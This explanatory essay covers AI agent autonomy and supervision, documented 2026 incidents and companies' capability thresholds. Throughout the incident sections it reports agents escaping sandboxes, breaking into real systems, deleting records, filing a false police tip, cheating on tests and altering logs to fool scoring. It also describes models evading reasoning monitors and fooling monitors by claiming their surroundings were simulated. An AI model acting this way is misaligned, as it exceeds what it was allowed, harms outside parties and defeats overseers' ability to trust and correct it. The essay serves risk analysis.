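New users of Claude Code let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes AI research, reports that the share passes 40% among people who have used it for about 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupt Claude also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Both rates can rise together because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when something looks wrong. Letting the agent run saves time, but it works only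 if the person is watching and can recognize a problem before the damage is done.

Growing trust is only one possible explanation. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may be changing a setting they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

Agents could still do far more alone than most users allow. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic illustrates this gap with Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours. Comparing that figure with the much shorter stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code exaggerates the gap, because time horizons measure how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent works.

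Models can already work more independently than users let them, so the risk of accidents can rise without a new model. If users review fewer actions before they happen next month, the share of mistakes that nobody stops will probably increase, even if the model's skill stays the same.

Software is also taking over some of the checking. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a classifier to review agent actions that existing rules do not cover. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and gives the agent the reason, and the agent can often find a safer method. Only about 7% of chats that use the classifier interrupt the user at all. People supervise these chats less, but whether total supervision has fallen depends on how well the classifier works.

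### The break-in at Hugging Face

One way to judge which factor was decisive in an accident is to ask whether changing only the model's skill, supervision or disposition would have prevented it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

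METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores.

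The attack required a lot of skill. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attack used at least three previously unknown security flaws, so a much weaker model would probably have failed. Epoch argues that this ability should not have surprised anyone, since several benchmarks had already shown it. It treats the models' choice to use the ability as a separate matter.

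Disposition helps explain that choice. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment, and most of those already on the message board joined anyway. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly all the rest to an internal research model of comparable scale, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent." That looks like a large difference in disposition, but the internal model may also have been more skilled or had more agents running.

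OpenAI later tested the same model with and without the scaffolding and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. Adding them could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test by more than a hundredfold. The setting can therefore change a model's behavior without changing its raw skill.

OpenAI also had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running the software on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One internal team had noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant these findings were. An alert led OpenAI to discover the agents' activity on July 19, eight days after they had begun running their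 own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Skill made the attack possible and the agents' disposition led them to attempt it, but supervision was the easiest of the three to fix. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The agents' independence also mattered, because they could not have kept the attack going for days if they had needed a person to choose each step.

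Cotra, one of the investigators, sees the incident as a much larger warning in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, and was surprised by how many cooperated and how often they risked their own tasks to help others. Some also altered records of their actions, mainly to fool the scoring system. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company.

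Most of the changes behind that judgment are in disposition: more cooperation, more ambitious goals and more deception. A takeover would also require agents to stay hidden from people for a long time, win over newer models and gain control of the company's systems. The agents at OpenAI were not trying very hard to hide, so the incident is little evidence of how well they could have hidden.

### Anthropic's four intrusions

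After the Hugging Face incident became public, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its own models had broken into real systems. The models were attempting hacking exercises with their cyber safeguards off. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon the task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
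| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed the attack was allowed |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Misread the evidence at first, then stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |

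In July, Anthropic said the first three cases it found were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this description was too generous. Researchers had rerun the models from various points in the incidents with edited evidence. If Mythos 5 had simply mistaken a real target for a simulated one, clearer signs that the target was real should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized.

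The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, yet it stopped on its own once it realized that the systems were real. This is only weak evidence of a better disposition at the same level of skill, because the model continued in most reruns and its restraint may have been luck. The evidence from newer models is stronger. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better or worse in a real one.

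Supervision failed for much longer than at OpenAI. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, with no person taking part. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. The company believes none of the intrusions would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

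A test by AISI shows that the setup error was not the whole explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model used that access to go beyond the exercise and take actions that affected real people or organizations.

A model's disposition can also weaken supervision. If the model rationalizes its actions, a monitor that relies on its explanation may make the same mistake. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the kind of behavior seen in these incidents. But those that review a model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's claims that everything was simulated.

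Skill affected how far these intrusions went more than whether they occurred. Two of the four involved models older than Mythos 5, and one of those two began with an unsupported assumption about a company's name. The later steps of the Mythos 5 attack were harder to carry out.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

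Filling in a form takes little skill, and a more capable model might have recognized that it should leave this one alone. The model showed poor judgment, but its instructions made this mistake likely, since some random webpages will contain forms with real consequences. The lack of supervision was decisive, because a person or a simple rule requiring approval before the model submitted anything could have stopped it.

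The incident was one of several that Anthropic found in its tests and internal work. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models submitting a sensitive form, exploiting a basic software flaw, and getting around restrictions on data or on their own tools. Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal and the behavior much less serious than in the four intrusions. An unsupervised agent can cause a catastrophe only if it also has the skill or access to do great damage.

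Known incidents are not enough to estimate how often agents misbehave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, agents both exceeded their assignment and engaged in some deception. The list depends on what companies and researchers notice and publish, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period.

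### How often different models cheat

Researchers have to give models the same tasks to compare their dispositions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat on ordinary work. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each version five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

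| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate in the table is almost 80 times the lowest, and skill alone does not explain the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, but it is not among those that cheated most. Gemini 4 Neon, also a leading model from November 2026, cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so lack of skill does not explain the results either. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter a great deal.

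A model that rarely misbehaves on ordinary tasks may still misbehave on others. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and simulated all the consequences. Gray Swan's figure is for a later version, so OpenAI may have improved the model in between. The tests may also measure different tendencies, since tidying up shared storage puts a model under different pressures from a difficult hacking exercise.

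Two months earlier, the institute had tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. That is reasonable, but the absence of cheating is weaker evidence of safety than cheating is of danger. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, partly because none had combined conflicting signs about whether a target was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

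Both sets of results are compatible with Redwood's first reason. Greater skill clearly does not have to bring more misconduct, as the comparison across companies shows, although it sometimes has within one company's series of models. Developers can therefore improve a model's disposition without reducing its skill, but they cannot assume that its disposition will improve as it becomes more capable.

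### Whether a catastrophe needs an independent AI

Some argue that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to make its own plans or understand how to gain power, as the systems in many accounts can. A person would supply the plan, decide when to act, guide the model through the important choices and hide the operation, while the model supplied the technical skill. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own, and people spent years planning its use. A government agency directing a much more capable tool could do far more harm, perhaps before anyone could build an AI able to plan such an operation alone.

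The argument is right that a catastrophe doesn't require an AI to act independently. It also shows that improving models' dispositions can only reduce the danger so far. An agent that always stays within its instructions will cause fewer accidents, but it remains dangerous if it also obeys a malicious user.

Skill can be enough, but this does not show that rising skill adds more risk than a falling need for guidance. Someone guiding the model has to understand its output, make good strategic decisions and keep the operation secret, possibly for years. Few people outside governments and large organizations can do all of that. As models need less guidance, this constraint weakens. It also matters less that large teams are hard to keep secret and that a single supervisor can only follow so much work.

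The argument's timing depends on models becoming highly skilled well before they can plan for themselves. In hacking, the gap between skill and planning had become small by July 2026. The agents at OpenAI assigned tasks to one another and adjusted their plans over several days without human direction. They also got in each other's way and pursued a pointless goal, so a competent human planner might have made them more dangerous. In biology, people still largely supply the judgment while models supply the labor, and Mythos 5.1 depended on its users' expertise to produce feasible plans.

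The argument also covers only intended harm, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted a model to break into another company. But none of these incidents came close to causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the case for catastrophic accidents depends on what more capable agents might do with more access. People have already caused catastrophes deliberately with far less capable tools.

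## How companies' risk thresholds treat skill and independence

AI companies have to choose safeguards before anyone knows which of these dangers is largest. Leading developers do this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. A threshold can depend on whom the model helps, how much harm those people could do with it, or whether the model needs a person at all.

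OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, "High" and "Critical," for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows it was still working on rules for training in late September. In November it rated its GPT-6.2 models on the existing levels, so the 2025 thresholds appear to remain in force. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework.

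| Company and area | Helping novices cause known harms | Helping experts cause new harms | Acting without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High | Critical | Critical |
| OpenAI, cyber | – | – | High for reasonably protected targets, Critical for hardened ones |
| OpenAI, AI research | – | High: a strong assistant for every researcher | Critical: fully automated research |
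| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | Known weapons | Novel weapons | – |
| Anthropic, cyber | – | Enhances sophisticated attacks | Automates sophisticated attacks |
| Anthropic, AI research | – | Two years of progress in one | Two years of progress in one |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Severe added harm by people with low to medium resources | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Severe added harm from major attacks | Severe added harm from major attacks | – |
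| Google DeepMind, AI research | – | Progress well above past rates | Does the work of a whole research team |

The cyber entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind date from January 2026, and Google DeepMind's other entries date from September 2025. Some entries appear twice because they measure a result regardless of who produces it. The AI research thresholds fit the columns only roughly because they measure the speed of progress rather than who could cause harm.

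### Known weapons and novel weapons

A model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's lower level for chemical and biological weapons, by significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher level, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In the spring of 2026, it covered giving groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

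Anthropic has since revised CB-2. When it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it mainly considered whether the model could replace the scarce specialists a team would need. This makes the minimum expertise required of a team relevant again, because a team that no longer has to recruit a rare specialist can attempt a novel weapon with less expertise of its own.

For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic judged the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place. It judged the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic therefore rated the remaining risk higher for novel weapons than for known ones. But novices weren't necessarily the smaller danger before safeguards, since Anthropic had built its biological safeguards mainly to stop them.

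OpenAI sets its risk thresholds for biology in nearly the same way. A model reaches High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, enough help to create known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a dangerous biological agent without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's two levels don't include this last condition.

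In AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would as an assistant, and Critical if it does the research by itself. In all three of OpenAI's areas, therefore, a model can reach Critical by working without people.

OpenAI counts a model's independence toward a threshold only in combination with a specific dangerous ability. It did not set a threshold for independence alone, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "long-range autonomy" among the areas for which the company was still developing threat models and tests.

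### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. By September 1, it had decided that the model met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

A model can reach the Critical threshold in cyber in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks that exploit them, without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

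Both conditions for Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber rating, require great skill and little human guidance. A model that had the skill but needed an expert's direction would stay below Critical, however much damage the expert did with it. An agent that broke into thousands of weakly protected organizations by itself would also stay below it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because models may have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered and used two flaws during the test that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system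 and combined them into working attacks.

These results are strong evidence of skill but weaker evidence of independence. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how much the experts contributed to the assessments they led. It also paraphrases the threshold as working "without a person guiding each step," which is a weaker condition than working without human intervention. An agent that needed a hint twice a day would meet only the weaker condition.

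AISI's tests have since filled much of that gap, because both Astra models compromised its Zero Energy network without human help. AISI considers this support for the Critical rating. In *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, Shanklin (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer." It is less clear whether these targets were hardened enough, since Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

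OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November and rated both Critical in cyber and High in biology (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also its first publicly released model to reach High in AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he can't confidently rule it out. He notes that they made only slight progress on the tests for that level.

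OpenAI's risk ratings have risen much faster in cyber than in biology. It released its first model rated High in cyber in February 2026 and its first rated Critical seven months later. In biology, its models were approaching High in June 2025 and had risen no further than High 17 months later. This fits the gap between hacking and biology in the trials.

### Where companies agree on hacking

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include all three companies. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it carries out a whole attack without human intervention.

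The Forum reasons that AI help that replaces specialized knowledge reduces the expertise, money or time an unskilled attacker needs. It also reasons that fully autonomous systems can work continuously on many targets at once, whereas the operator's skill and availability limit human-directed attacks.

More companies mention automation in their thresholds than mention the attacker's skill. The Forum lists six companies' thresholds, and only two of them mention how skilled the attacker is. Microsoft refers to low-skilled or low-to-medium-skilled people, and Amazon to someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. The definitions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI would apply equally to a beginner and a government agency. Every company except Google DeepMind mentions finding new flaws, and the same five mention some degree of automation.

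The Frontier Model Forum also finds that the frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. The claim that they gain less is doubtful, since the best-documented espionage campaign of 2025 came from a skilled group that used Claude to multiply its own labor. The claim about norms applies better to some governments than to others.

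Microsoft comes closest to directly comparing help for novices with help for experts. A model reaches Microsoft's Critical level if it meaningfully helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or if it enables a well-resourced expert to use new strategies against hardened targets. The company treats these as equally serious, but the Forum's table doesn't estimate the harm from each. The Forum leaves open how to compare help that creates many novice attackers with help that lets one group carry out a very large attack.

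Google DeepMind avoids comparing skill with independence by using added expected harm as its standard. In principle, this standard measures more attackers, more attempts and greater damage on the same scale, as the formula for deliberate attacks does, but someone still has to estimate each term. The Forum considers thresholds based directly on risk hard to use for this reason, and most companies prefer to measure abilities instead.

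### Sooner for the floor, more strictly for the ceiling

In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic both set their lower threshold at help for novices and their higher one at help for experts. OpenAI's stated reason is that a model at its lower threshold, High, could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while one at its higher threshold, Critical, could create unprecedented ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

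So OpenAI acts sooner on models that could help novices make known weapons, but more strictly on models that could help create novel ones. This order alone doesn't show that it expects novices to cause more harm in total. A company could believe that most of the risk comes from novel weapons and still set an earlier threshold for known ones, because it expects models to be able to help with those first.

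These thresholds leave out experts who get help with known harms. In Righetti's risk model, doubling the laboratory success of biology PhDs alone raises total risk more than doubling the success of everyone else. But if only the PhDs improved, no novice would have gained anything and nobody would have made a new kind of weapon, so neither OpenAI's two conditions about helping people nor Anthropic's level for known weapons would apply.

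A threshold based on novices can still catch the largest eventual increase, but, like a trial with novices, it gives a late warning. Companies could address this by adding a condition for experts who become much more productive with known threats. Anthropic already collects some of the evidence this condition would require, since its red-teamers rate how much time a model saves them.

Anthropic's most cautious decision on cyber risk was to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners, largely because of the model's hacking ability. The company says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Under the policy, it reported conclusions on four risks: known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Hacking was not one of them, so written thresholds are an incomplete guide to how a company weighs risks.

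Anthropic's threshold for AI research is whether AI compresses two years of progress into one, with no separate weight given to skill or independence. AI could cross it by helping researchers who still direct all the work or by replacing nearly all of them, which would leave far fewer people able to notice a problem. In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

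### Different risks need different safeguards

The balance between these risks affects what a company should spend money on. If the main danger is that many novices gain access, refusals are a natural first defense, because novices have to ask for most of what they need. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once about 60% of the time.

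Companies therefore also look for misuse across many requests. OpenAI monitors high-risk users across conversations and makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from them. Neither measure works once people can download a model, because they can remove its refusals and run it where the developer can't monitor them. A company that worries mostly about novices therefore has a strong reason to limit the release of model weights, the internal numbers people need to run a model themselves.

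Refusals work less well against experts, because their requests often look like ordinary professional work and refusing them all would stop defenders too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this tradeoff, acknowledging that its limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses. Companies can instead check who the user is. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities and planned a later program for defenders. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company later released GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialized model, only to authorized security researchers.

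Vetting depends on credentials, which don't reveal intent. In the biology cases Anthropic disclosed, the users were working scientists, many of whom would probably have passed a credential check. Vetting also doesn't keep an agent within its limits once an approved user starts it, as the penetration-testing study showed. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the scope researchers set, which deals with this problem but not with users' intent.

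Nobody asked for the break-in at Hugging Face, so refusing bad requests or vetting users would not have prevented it. Agents that act unsupervised need containment, which limits what they can reach, and monitoring, which lets people or software stop them. OpenAI now isolates its riskier training and test systems from the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release, including a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

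The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that, under the 2025 framework, only the cyber category triggered safeguards against misaligned models, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models. The July incident exposed another weakness, because the stricter requirement for safeguards during development did not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack but was rated only High. OpenAI has since required monitoring for models at Sol's level, which in effect lowers the level of skill at which it guards against independent action.

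Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at this in some tests. He expects this kind of monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most, although monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. If he is right, companies will have to rely more on limiting what agents can access.

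### When the agent no longer needs the person being tested

A trial with novices can make a dangerous model look safe if the participants worsen the model's performance. Yet a threshold about helping novices seems to call for such a trial.

On the molecular biology questions in the computer-based study, for example, novices with AI scored below experts, but a model alone scored above them. Suppose a company's threshold is "raises a novice to the level of an expert." The model would fall below that threshold based on the novices' scores, but a novice who submitted the model's answers unchanged would pass it easily. The study accurately measures what those novices did, but it doesn't measure what they could have achieved by interfering less.

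A company relying on RAND's first cybersecurity study might likewise have concluded that its models gave unskilled attackers little help. A trial of people using chatbots could not have shown what an agent would do alone, even with the newer models from the second study.

Companies could also make the opposite mistake by setting a threshold that requires no human intervention at all. That would exclude an agent that needs only a click of approval, although Feng and colleagues consider it about as risky as one that needs no approval.

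A company could avoid both errors by running the same task in several ways and using the best result:

*success available to a novice = the highest of (novice with a chatbot, novice directing an agent, agent alone)*

For tasks on a computer, the last of these is usually the cheapest to measure, so companies can test it on every new model and save trials with people for checking the other two. Anthropic did something similar in its virology trial, where it also ran Mythos Preview as an agent. The combined measure would have changed the virology result little, but would have nearly doubled the score on the molecular biology questions.

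Physical laboratory work is harder to test this way. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a Sequitur Research exercise that measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its initial results. A simulation can show whether a model can work out what to do next, but not whether a novice or a robot could carry out the physical steps.
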